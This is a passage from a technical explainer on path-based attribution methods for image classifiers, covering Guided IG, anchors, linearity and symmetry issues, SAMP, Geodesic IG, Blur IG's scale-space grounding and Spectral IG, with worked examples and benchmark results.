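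3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values until the total distance left, summed over all pixels, has fallen by $1/T$ of its original amount. If the selected pixels finish before that, select the next 10% using the same gradient and continue.
4. Update the running totals as in any path method.

The function $g(x, y) = x + 3xy$ is simple enough to work through by hand. Its partial derivatives are $1 + 3y$ for $x$ and $3x$ for $y$. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a total length of 2, so each of the four steps moves one feature by 0.5.

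| Step | Starting point | Derivatives for $x$ and $y$ | Movement | Credit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | $y$ to 0.5 | 0 to $y$ |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2.5 and 0 | $y$ to 1 | 0 to $y$ |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 4 and 0 | $x$ to 0.5 | 2 to $x$ |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 4 and 1.5 | $x$ to 1 | 2 to $x$ |

In the last two steps $y$ still has the smaller derivative, but it has already reached its input value, so $x$ moves instead. The attributions are (4, 0).

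On a photograph, Guided IG tends to reveal the background before the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues compare the IG and Guided IG paths at their midpoints for a picture of a flower pot. At that point, IG shows the whole picture at half brightness, while Guided IG has brightened the pixels to which the network was least sensitive and will brighten the others later.

The ripple example, changed slightly to $F = x_3 + 0.01\sin(500(x_1 - 0.999x_2))$, shows why moving the pixels in a different order removes noise. All three pixels again rise from 0 to 0.5. IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of about 2.47 and −2.47. Guided IG moves $x_3$ first because its derivative is only 1, then $x_2$ because its derivative is always 0.1% smaller in size than that of $x_1$. As $x_2$ moves alone, it crosses the ripple's peaks and troughs, and its contributions cancel. If the steps are small enough to follow the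 ripple, both irrelevant pixels score around 0.01 or less, and $x_3$ still scores 0.5.

Without the factor 0.999, the two derivatives are always equal in size. The published rule selects tied features together, so both pixels brighten at the same rate and receive attributions of 2.5 and −2.5, as in IG. Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but a batch of 10% of 150,528 features contains about 15,000, and features that move in the same batch can still build up opposing scores.

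### Cost and path length

IG's intermediate images are known in advance, so a computer can process many of them at once. Guided IG uses the gradient from one step to determine the next image, so the steps for a single photograph must run in sequence, though a computer can still process several photographs in parallel. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, report about 1 second per image for IG and 5 seconds for Guided IG.

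No pixel reverses direction, so the total movement summed over pixels is the same as on the straight line, but the Euclidean length can be greater. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) one feature at a time gives a path of length 2 instead of 1.41. With $N$ features, the path can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the line, which is 388 times for an RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels. A longer path is harder to approximate with a fixed number of steps. It can also pass through images in which some pixels have full brightness while their neighbours are still black, and a network's gradients on such images may have little to do with its behaviour on photographs.

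### Anchors

To limit these detours, Kapishnikov and colleagues add a penalty to the objective for distance from the straight line. They approximate the penalty with anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. $K$ anchors split the line into $K + 1$ equal segments, and the greedy algorithm runs on each segment separately. With one anchor and a black baseline, every pixel must reach half its final brightness before any pixel goes further. More anchors bring the path closer to IG's.

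For $g = x + 3xy$, one anchor changes the attributions from (4, 0) to (3.25, 0.75), which is halfway to IG's (2.5, 1.5). With 20 anchors they are about (2.57, 1.43), almost the same as IG's. In the modified ripple example, 20 anchors still cut the irrelevant scores from 2.47 to about 0.12. An anchored path can therefore divide credit roughly as IG does for interactions that extend over the whole path, and still remove noise from short, steep ripples. This may be why anchored versions often score better than both IG and unanchored Guided IG.

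Another way to limit detours is to cap how far the path may stray from the straight line. Kavak and Wachinger report that the released code uses 25% of features per step and a maximum distance of 0.02, where 0 would give the straight line itself. Results from that code can therefore differ from those of the unanchored algorithm in the 2021 paper.

### Shared credit goes to one feature

The function $g = x + 3xy$ has a term that depends on $x$ alone, equal to 1 at the input, and an interaction term equal to 3. IG splits the 3 equally between $x$ and $y$, so the attributions are (2.5, 1.5). Guided IG assigns the entire 3 to $x$, so they are (4, 0). Setting $y$ back to 0 would lower the output from 4 to 1, so a score of 0 for $y$ is hard to defend as a measure of what the function relies on.

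The greedy rule causes this shift without reducing noise. Both partial derivatives of $g$ are positive or zero everywhere between baseline and input, so every monotone path, including the straight line, has a noise objective of exactly 4, the lowest possible value. The rule moved $y$ first because $y$ has no effect while $x$ is 0, and the feature that moves later receives the attribution for the interaction.

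The same thing can happen in an image. If the network recognises a beak by a bright patch next to a dull one, the patch with the larger gradient early in the path may receive most of the pair's attribution. The map then looks sparser and cleaner, even if the network depends on both patches.

### Linearity fails

An attribution method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the models' separate attributions. IG is linear because it integrates both models' gradients along the same line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path method as one whose path depends only on the input and the baseline, which guarantees linearity. Guided IG's path also depends on the model, so Guided IG is not guaranteed to be linear.

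Adding the function $h = 2y$ to $g$ gives a counterexample. Guided IG gives (0, 2) for $h$, and adding this to the attributions for $g$ gives (4, 2). But for $g + h = x + 3xy + 2y$, the derivatives at (0, 0) are 1 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so $x$ moves first and gains 1 while $y$ is still 0. Then $y$ moves with a derivative of 5, and the result is (1, 5). Adding a term that does not involve $x$ has cut the attribution of $x$ from 4 to 1. IG gives (2.5, 3.5) whether we add its attributions for $g$ and $h$ or compute them directly for $g + h$.

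Sarpong and Commey's table of axioms lists Guided IG as satisfying linearity, but this example shows that it doesn't. The 2021 paper doesn't claim linearity and leaves additivity for further study. Multiplying a model by a constant doesn't violate linearity, because the order of the derivatives stays the same.

Linearity matters when people compare classes. With IG, subtracting the "sparrow" map from the "finch" map gives the map for the difference between the two logits. Guided IG follows one path for finch, another for sparrow and possibly another for the difference, so subtracting the maps generally gives a different result. The same problem affects ensembles that average several networks.

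*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, every attribution method that satisfies four conditions is an average over monotone paths, with weights that do not depend on the model. The conditions are completeness, linearity, a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, and no negative scores if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output. Guided IG satisfies all of these except linearity, so the theorem does not cover it.

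Guided IG's results also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose we rescale $y$ in $g + h$ to run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $y$ at the baseline falls from 2 to 0.2, so Guided IG moves $y$ first, and the attributions change from (1, 5) to (4, 2). This matters little for photographs, because pixels share one brightness scale, but it would matter for a table with columns for age and income.

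### The symmetry dispute

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry. In their proof, two interchangeable features have the same baseline value and the same input value. While their current values are equal, so are their partial derivatives, and the rule selects both or neither. They therefore stay equal along the whole path and receive the same score. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Guided IG moves both features together and gives each a score of 1/2, as IG does.

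This seems to conflict with the original claim that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021) give a proof in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that helps resolve the conflict. They take a fixed path on which the values of two such features differ at some point, then construct a symmetric function that gives the features unequal scores on that path. The argument doesn't work against Guided IG, because changing the function also changes the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues likewise note that the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, while Guided IG finds a path that preserves it for the given function.

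Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, state that Guided IG does not preserve symmetry. They argue that a path that depends on gradients no longer treats features the same way when their order changes, but they give no counterexample. They also describe the algorithm in reverse, with the steepest features moving first. The original proof that Guided IG preserves symmetry is more convincing, because the greedy rule uses only the sizes of the derivatives, so relabelling the features just relabels the path.

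However, the guarantee covers only exact symmetry. If the input for $x_1x_2$ is (1.01, 1) instead of (1, 1), both features begin to move together, but $x_1$ moves slightly faster because it has further to go. Its derivative, which equals $x_2$, is then the smaller one, so $x_1$ moves alone to its final value and gets zero attribution. The attributions jump from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1.01), or to (1.01, 0) if the input is (1, 1.01). IG gives each feature 0.505 in both cases. Guided IG's scores are therefore not continuous in the input, although Sarpong and Commey also describe the method as continuous. Anchors greatly reduce the jump. With 20 anchors, the input (1.01, 1) gets about (0.48, 0.53).

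### Other model-dependent paths

There are many possible rules for choosing a path that depends on the model, and they can give completely different attributions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, propose SAMP, which nearly reverses Guided IG's order. It multiplies each pixel's partial derivative by the distance the pixel still has to travel, and moves the pixels with the largest products first. For $g = x + 3xy$, the basic version of SAMP moves $x$ first and gives (1, 3), while Guided IG gives (4, 0).

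SAMP's stated aim is to concentrate the attributions on a few features by maximizing their variance. For three features, Zhang and colleagues prefer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). On $g$, the greedy search does not achieve this aim, because it gives (1, 3), which has a variance of 1, while (4, 0) has a variance of 4. Concentration is a preference about how the result should look, but a network may well rely on many pixels about equally. SAMP improves deletion and insertion scores, but its rule of adding the pixels that raise the output fastest closely resembles the insertion test.

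Geodesic IG, from Salek and Enguehard, looks for the shortest path under a distance measure based on the model's gradients, which makes paths through steep regions longer. For a single output, a path's length is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it, so every path on which the output never falls ties for shortest. For $g$, both the straight line and Guided IG's path meet this condition, so the definition alone doesn't determine which to use. The approximation used for images takes about 840 seconds per image.

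Salek and Enguehard also propose an axiom that the absolute values of the attributions must sum to the absolute change in output. Any path that reaches the lowest value of the noise objective satisfies it. They present Geodesic IG as the only path-based method that satisfies the axiom in general. However, no path method can satisfy it for $5x_1 - 5x_2$ between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), because every path gives attributions of 2.5 and −2.5 while the output does not change.

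### The closed-path test

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a photograph and a trained network, so Kapishnikov and colleagues built a case where they could argue that a particular answer is correct. Their path runs from an image $A$ to a random point $B$, then to another random point $C$, and back to $A$. They define the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. Reversing a closed path flips the sign of each pixel's score, so the average for each pixel is zero.

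In the test, they computed attributions for the three legs separately and added them up, counting any nonzero total on a pixel as error. They averaged the squared errors over 50 random routes for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. Guided IG reduced this average from IG's $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ on MobileNet, from $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ on Inception and from $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ on ResNet. Because the errors are squared, the typical leftover score is roughly half as large as with IG.

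This is good evidence that Guided IG accumulates less credit that depends on the route, but little evidence about whether the remaining credit goes to the right pixels. A useless method that always assigns the entire change in output to the top-left pixel would have an error of exactly zero, because the changes over the three legs cancel, and it would satisfy completeness too. A method can also reduce its error just by producing smaller scores, because the test doesn't adjust for their overall size.

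A leftover score can also come from an interaction between features rather than from noise. For example, $x_1x_2$ is smooth, but the interaction between its two features leaves both IG and Guided IG with scores of (−1/2, 1/2) after the closed route from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back to (0, 0).

### Results on photographs and retinas

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured localization on three sets of human-annotated images: about 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retina scans, which a network checks for diabetic eye disease. For the two photograph sets, they kept only images whose correct class was among the network's top five predictions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve with a black baseline.

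| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

On photographs, Guided IG clearly improves on IG. But SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over several copies of the image with random noise added, improves IG more. On Inception, IG with SmoothGrad scores 0.773, against 0.712 for Guided IG. Unanchored Guided IG with SmoothGrad scores 0.776, hardly better than IG with SmoothGrad. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two techniques probably remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, however, the combination reaches 0.795.

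On the retina scans, by contrast, Guided IG without anchors scores lower than IG (0.619 versus 0.833). It scores 0.850 with 10 anchors and 0.863 with 20. This recovery suggests that long detours cause the low score, although the paper doesn't test this directly. The 0.03 gain over IG is based on 165 scans and has no reported margin of error, so it is much less certain than the 0.21 drop.

The next table gives the area under the softmax information curve, with IG and Guided IG averaged over a black and a white baseline.

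| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.423 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |

The first three columns are for ImageNet, where unanchored Guided IG gains little. On Open Images it falls from 0.694 to 0.634, although its localization with the same pair of baselines rises from 0.572 to 0.625. Its high scores thus fall more often on the annotated object, but the regions it picks out restore less of the network's confidence. Anchors fix this, and 40 do at least as well as 20 on every network. On ImageNet, all the versions remain far below Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network and uses no path.

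The benefit of the new path also depends on the baseline. Replacing the black baseline with two random ones raises IG's localization score on Inception from 0.655 to 0.689, which is more than half the gain from using Guided IG with a black baseline. Unanchored Guided IG scores 0.722 with the random baselines, so its lead over IG shrinks from 0.057 to 0.033. On Open Images, the lead shrinks from 0.073 to 0.007.

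## Blur integrated gradients

Guided IG changes the order in which pixels brighten but leaves the black baseline in place, so a black pixel still gets no attribution. Blur integrated gradients (Blur IG) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced the method for images and sound in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. They argue that the information in such data lies in edges, textures and frequencies, and that a single pixel or moment of sound is never informative on its own.

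### The path from blurred to sharp

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. For an image $z$, the blurred image at scale $\alpha$ is

$$L(x,y,\alpha)=\frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\sum_{m,\,n}e^{-(m^2+n^2)/\alpha}\,z(x-m,\,y-n),$$

where $m$ and $n$, the offsets to the neighbouring pixels, run over all whole numbers. The formula printed in the 2020 paper has $x^2+y^2$ in the exponent, which would give every neighbour the same weight. The paper also calls $\alpha$ the variance, but the variance along each axis is $\alpha/2$. The standard deviation, which measures the width of the blur in pixels, is therefore $\sigma=\sqrt{\alpha/2}$.

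Blur IG is the path method for this family of images:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y)=\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F}{\partial L}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

$L$ is the value of pixel $(x,y)$ at scale $\alpha$. The limits run from infinity to 0 because the path begins at full blur. The path depends on the input image but not on the network, so Blur IG is linear in the model, unlike Guided IG. We can also compute all the intermediate images in advance.

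In practice, Blur IG starts at a finite maximum blur and sums over a limited number of steps, so the result depends on how those steps are spaced. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran Blur IG with a maximum $\sigma$ of 35 pixels and 200 steps. If those steps were equal in $\alpha$, as in Xu and colleagues' published sum, the last one would go from $\sigma\approx2.5$ to the sharp photograph, restoring most of the fine detail at once. With steps equal in $\sigma$, 17 of the 200 would fall below $\sigma=3$. *Strengthening Interpretability* found that the images on its blur path hardly changed until about the last 10% of the steps.

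### Diffusion and edges

Brightness spreads under a growing blur as heat spreads through a metal plate. Both follow the diffusion equation, which for this choice of $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}=\frac14\nabla^2L .$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2L$ is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. It is positive where a pixel is darker than its surroundings and negative where the pixel is brighter, so blurring lightens dark spots and dims bright ones.

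Blurring an image and then taking its Laplacian gives the same result as filtering the image with the Laplacian of the Gaussian kernel $G$. Xu and colleagues use this to rewrite the integral as

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}=\frac14\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F}{\partial L}\cdot\big((\nabla^2G)*z\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $*$ stands for filtering. The Laplacian of Gaussian is a standard edge detector. It responds to edges and blobs of roughly the size of the blur and gives zero in uniform areas. At each scale, Blur IG therefore multiplies the network's gradient by a map of the edges at that scale.

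The edge map comes from the photograph alone, so it would affect the attributions of any network. Ordinary IG has a similar built-in bias, because it multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Xu and colleagues show that, on a picture of a baboon, IG with a black baseline emphasizes the light parts of the animal, while IG with a greyscale copy as baseline emphasizes its pink face and bottom. Blur IG emphasizes the outline of the head and limbs. They describe Blur IG as biased toward shape and IG as biased toward colour. Kim and colleagues also observe that Blur IG's attributions gather along the object's silhouette.

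### Choosing the maximum blur

Blur IG requires the user to choose a maximum blur, although its paper presents it as a method without a baseline parameter. Xu and colleagues say this blur should be large enough to leave an image without information. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. At $\sigma=35$, stripes that repeat every 50 pixels disappear, but a pattern that spans a 224-pixel image once keeps 62% of its contrast, so a white bird on a dark lawn would still show as a pale smudge.

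By completeness, the attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the score of the blurred starting image. If the network already gives the blurred image some probability of being a bird, the attributions don't explain that part of the score. More blur removes the remaining shapes, but if no brightness leaks out at the borders, the image approaches a uniform field of the photograph's average colour. For a close-up of a lemon, the path would then start from yellow.

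### The scale-space axioms

Xu and colleagues chose blurring because they worried that intermediate images could contain features absent from the original photograph. An attribution method usually treats a drop in the score as the effect of removing a feature, but if the alteration also adds a feature, the score may change because of the addition. A baseline of random noise, for example, adds spots. In one of their examples, IG with such a baseline highlights unrelated areas outside a starfish.

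Scale-space theory, which studies an image together with all its smoothed versions, offers a way to rule this out. Lindeberg (1997), in *Causality*, credits the first proof that the smoothing must be Gaussian to Jan Koenderink, who required that no new level surfaces appear as the blur increases. A level surface joins all points of equal brightness across the image and across scales. Xu and colleagues use a theorem that Lindeberg published in 1990, which considers every way of blurring that applies the same weighted average at each pixel. Only the Gaussian satisfies four further conditions:

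- Symmetry: the blur treats left and right, and horizontal and vertical, alike.
- The semigroup property: one blur followed by another equals a single larger blur of the same kind. Variances add, so blurring with $\sigma=3$ and then $\sigma=4$ equals blurring once with $\sigma=5$.
- Continuity: a small change in scale produces a small change in the image.
- Causality: as the blur increases, a local maximum of brightness never gets brighter and a local minimum never gets darker.

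An informal argument shows why these conditions leave so little choice. The semigroup property means that one fixed rule turns each blurred image into the next, slightly more blurred one. Suppose the rule sets a pixel's rate of change from the brightness and its derivatives at that point. Causality forbids a positive rate at a maximum, whatever the image. A term in the brightness itself would violate this for either positive or negative values, as would a fourth derivative, which can have either sign at a maximum. First derivatives are zero there, so causality allows them, but symmetry excludes them because they would shift the image sideways. This leaves second derivatives, which symmetry weights equally in the two directions. The result is the diffusion equation, which is solved by blurring with a Gaussian. *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2026) presents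 a more general version, in which the amount of smoothing may differ between directions.

### What the axioms leave open

Under causality, every pixel on the path stays between the photograph's darkest and brightest values. The straight path to a black baseline violates causality because dimming the picture makes its dark spots darker, although it creates no new ones. A random baseline also creates new maxima and minima.

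In images, however, blurring can create new structure. The guarantee in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) that the number of maxima and minima cannot grow covers only one-dimensional signals. For signals of any dimension, the paper guarantees only that existing maxima don't rise and existing minima don't fall. For example, a low, broad hill may be joined to a higher one by a narrow ridge that climbs all the way, so that the low hill has no peak of its own. Blurring wears down the narrow ridge faster than the hills, which can leave a dip between them and turn the low hill into a separate peak. *The Relevance of Non-generic Events in Scale Space Models* (Kuijper and Florack, 2002) cites a proof by James Damon that such events are to be expected in typical images of two or more dimensions. It adds that people rarely find them in practice,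 so they probably matter little for Blur IG.

The theory also describes continuous images, while a program works on a grid of pixels. Lindeberg found that sampling the Gaussian at whole pixels, as in the formula for $L$, works very well when $\sigma$ is above about 1 but poorly at very fine scales. Every blur path passes through these fine scales just before it reaches the photograph. At $\sigma=0.3$, the weights add up to about 1.8 instead of 1, so the image would become much too bright unless the program rescales the weights.

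A larger gap is that the axioms constrain only the images, not $F$, so the gradients can still be large and erratic at a blurred photograph, which is unlike the sharp pictures most classifiers train on. A blurred image can also resemble a different object. When Xu and colleagues gradually sharpened blurred pictures of lemons, the most common wrong label just before the prediction switched to "lemon" was "ping-pong ball". Blurring had only removed the lemon's texture, yet the network predicted a different object. Part of the change in the lemon score may therefore reflect the competing class.

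### Two pixels and three

Blur IG and standard IG can give different attributions even for a two-pixel image. Let the input be (1, 0) and the output be $F=x_1-x_2$, which responds to the edge between the pixels. Full blur turns the input into (0.5, 0.5). Along the path from there back to the input, the first pixel rises by 0.5 where its derivative is 1, and the second falls by 0.5 where its derivative is −1, so Blur IG attributes 0.5 to each. On standard IG's straight line from black to the input, the second pixel stays at 0, so IG gives (1, 0).

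The dark pixel now gets credit, which makes sense for an edge detector. This is due entirely to the new baseline, because the function is additive and so every path from (0.5, 0.5) to the input gives the same attributions. With two pixels, the blur path is also the straight line from the blurred image to the input.

Three pixels in a row are enough to separate the two effects. Let the input be (1, 0, 0), and let neighbouring pixels exchange brightness in proportion to their difference until all three equal 1/3. The blur path for the two dark pixels is then

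$$x_2=\frac{1-u^3}{3},\qquad x_3=\frac13-\frac u2+\frac{u^3}{6},$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at full blur to 1 at the input. For the output $F=x_2x_3$, the three methods give these attributions:

| Path | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Blur path | −0.014 | −0.097 |

The new baseline gives both dark pixels a score, but the path divides the total unequally. The third pixel is farther from the bright one, so it loses the brightness it gained from the blur earlier, while the second is still close to 1/3. The third pixel therefore receives seven times as much of the attribution as the second.

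The two pixels are interchangeable in $F$ and have equal values at both ends of the path, so Blur IG does not preserve symmetry in the sense used to justify the straight line. Xu and colleagues accept this, arguing that the symmetry condition ignores where the features are, which makes sense for words in a sentence but not for pixels in a picture.

### Are the intermediate images more natural?

To test whether the blur path passes through more natural images, Xu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes with 50 correctly classified pictures each. For every picture, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave before it reached the correct one. They then measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". The distance is the number of steps up from both labels to the nearest shared concept.

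The average WordNet distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. A paired t-test for a true difference greater than 0.25 was barely significant, with $t=1.674$ against a threshold of 1.6604. The difference is probably real but small, at about 6%. For lemons, the distance was smaller for IG, whose most frequent wrong label was "jackfruit", although a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon. The test examines only the labels along the path, so a good result doesn't mean the attributions are right.

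### Localization

Xu and colleagues compared the attributions with human annotations on 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retina scans. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for both sets and the F1 score for the scans. The F1 score combines the share of the annotated area that the attribution map covers with the share of the map that lies inside the annotated area.

| Method | ImageNet, area | Retina scans, area | Retina scans, F1 |
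|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, random baselines | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

On ImageNet, Blur IG improves on black-baseline IG by 0.028, but adding a white baseline to IG achieves two thirds of that gain without a new kind of path. XRAI, which divides the image into regions and sums the IG scores in each, does far better than either. Filled-in regions have an advantage here because the annotations are boxes around whole objects. Xu and colleagues note that the division into regions does not depend on the network. They think XRAI loses some faithfulness in exchange for more coherent pictures, and add that it could use Blur IG's scores instead of IG's.

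On the retina scans, Blur IG nearly ties with IG. It has the largest area, but only by 0.003 over black-baseline IG, and its F1 score is lower than those of all three versions of IG. In one scan, IG with a random baseline assigned attribution to a bright spot caused by the camera, while Blur IG did not.

The clearest evidence about which features the network uses comes from a photograph of a container that it classified as eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the label, as water jugs. This supports Blur IG's map, though only for that photograph.

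*Strengthening Interpretability* compared Blur IG with black-baseline IG on ten networks, and the results depended heavily on the measure. Blur IG had the higher insertion score on only four networks, but it scored higher on nine under a version of the softmax information curve that uses structural similarity to the original image instead of file size. Its insertion scores also differed widely between similar networks, with 0.430 on ResNet-101 but 0.140 on ResNet-152, and 0.039 on VGG-16 but 0.256 on VGG-19. Such large gaps are unexpected and suggest that some detail of the set-up may have affected the scores.

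### The scale at which a network recognizes something

A blur path orders the image's content by size, so it can show at what level of detail the network's score rises. Most of the attribution builds up between $\sigma=6$ and $\sigma=3$ for pictures of steel arch bridges, and between $\sigma=3$ and $\sigma=0$ for pictures of Maltese dogs. At $\sigma=3$, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 89% of their contrast, while those that repeat every 8 pixels keep only 6%. So the network can recognize the bridge from its large shapes but needs fine texture to tell one breed of dog from another. Object size doesn't explain the difference, because both bridges and dogs usually fill the frame in ImageNet.

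By completeness, the attributions between $\sigma=6$ and $\sigma=3$ sum to the change in the model's output between those two blurred images. Blurring the image and plotting the output therefore gives the total for each range of scales without computing gradients. The gradients show where the important features are at each scale.

Xu and colleagues also applied Blur IG to a network that labels sounds. Its input is a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. As they blurred a violin recording, the network's top label changed from violin to synthesizer and then to singing bowl, both of which sound smoother than a violin. They take this as a sign that the path is natural. As with the lemon, it also means the blurred recordings contain evidence for other instruments.

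The network labelled the same recording both "violin" and "music", and the attributions for the two labels differed. For "violin", the attributions had a positive sum over the upper half of the frequencies and a negative sum over the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the ratio was about −33 to 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on lower frequencies for "music", and a set of seven violin recordings showed a similar pattern. But if the "music" ratio also lists the upper half first, the attributions for "music" have a negative sum. By completeness, the "music" score would then be lower for the real recording than for the blurred one, and the map would mostly explain why the score fell.

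### Spectral integrated gradients

Kim and colleagues proposed another route from coarse to fine in May 2026. Spectral integrated gradients (Spectral IG) keeps the black baseline and uses singular value decomposition, which writes any grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one vertical profile multiplied by one horizontal profile. For each colour channel,

$$x-x'=\sum_i d_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad d_1\ge d_2\ge\dots\ge0,$$

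where the singular value $d_i$ measures the strength of pattern $i$. Adding up the first $k$ patterns gives the closest possible approximation to the image, in squared error, among all grids that need no more than $k$ patterns.

The path brings in the strong patterns first. At position $\alpha$, pattern $i$ has reached a fraction $\phi_i$ of its full strength:

$$\phi_i(\alpha)=\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\alpha-s_i}{\omega},0\right),1\right),\qquad s_i=(1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{d_i}{d_1}\right).$$

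The overlap $\omega$ is the share of the path over which each pattern appears. Kim and colleagues use $\omega=0.4$. With $\omega=1$, all the patterns grow together and the path is the straight line.

A four-pixel image with rows (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) is the sum of two patterns. The first is 0.6 everywhere and has a singular value of 1.2. The second adds 0.3 to the bright pixels, subtracts 0.3 from the dark ones and has a singular value of 0.6. The first pattern grows between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.4$, and the second between $\alpha=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.7$. The dark pixels rise to 0.525 and then fall to 0.3, so pixels can reverse direction on this path, as they can on many blur paths.

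Patterns arrive in order of strength rather than size, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Fine vertical stripes across a whole image form a single pattern and can arrive first, though a blur would remove them almost at once. The schedule also barely separates the starting points of weak patterns. One with a tenth of the largest singular value starts at 0.54, and one with a hundredth starts at 0.594.

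Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on three networks and three image sets (ImageNet, pets and flowers). Their main measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The last column averages their results over all nine combinations of network and image set.

| Method | ResNet-18, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | Inception-v3, ImageNet | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
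| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.288 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.390 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.407 |

Spectral IG leads on ImageNet, but Blur IG beats it with ResNet-18 on pets (0.546 against 0.521) and flowers (0.263 against 0.253). Spectral IG also comes first on ROAD, a removal test designed so that the shape of the removed area reveals less, scoring 0.267 against Blur IG's 0.252 on ResNet-18. Spectral IG's highest-scored point falls on the object in 66.9% of cases, against 64.8% for Blur IG. Spectral IG takes about 1.2 seconds per image, 16% longer than IG.

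A smaller experiment on 500 ImageNet pictures compared black baselines with blurred copies of the photographs. With ResNet-18, the blurred baseline raised ordinary IG's DiffID from 0.156 to 0.304, close to the 0.312 that Blur IG reached in the main test, even though IG still followed a straight path. On this network and measure, Blur IG seems to owe nearly all its advantage over IG to its blurred starting point. Spectral IG's lead over IG also shrank, from 0.189 with the black baseline to 0.010 with the blurred one. Google Cloud's Vertex AI service offers IG with a straight path from a blurred image and cites Blur IG as the motivation.

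Going from coarse to fine is not enough by itself, either. Kim and colleagues replaced only the singular value decomposition in their method, using three standard ways of splitting an image by level of detail. Averaged over the nine combinations, DiffID was 0.351 for a Laplacian pyramid, 0.335 for wavelets and 0.273 for the discrete cosine transform, compared with 0.405 for the singular value decomposition. The cosine transform, which sorts the image directly by frequency, did worse than the straight line, which scored 0.288.

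The results also depend on the settings. On pets with ResNet-18, raising the overlap from 0.5 to 0.6 cut DiffID from 0.518 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path had become too much like the straight line, but 0.363 is lower than the straight line's score of 0.379. Using logits instead of softmax outputs lowered the score in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. Since DiffID measures changes in probability, it may favour attributions computed from probabilities.

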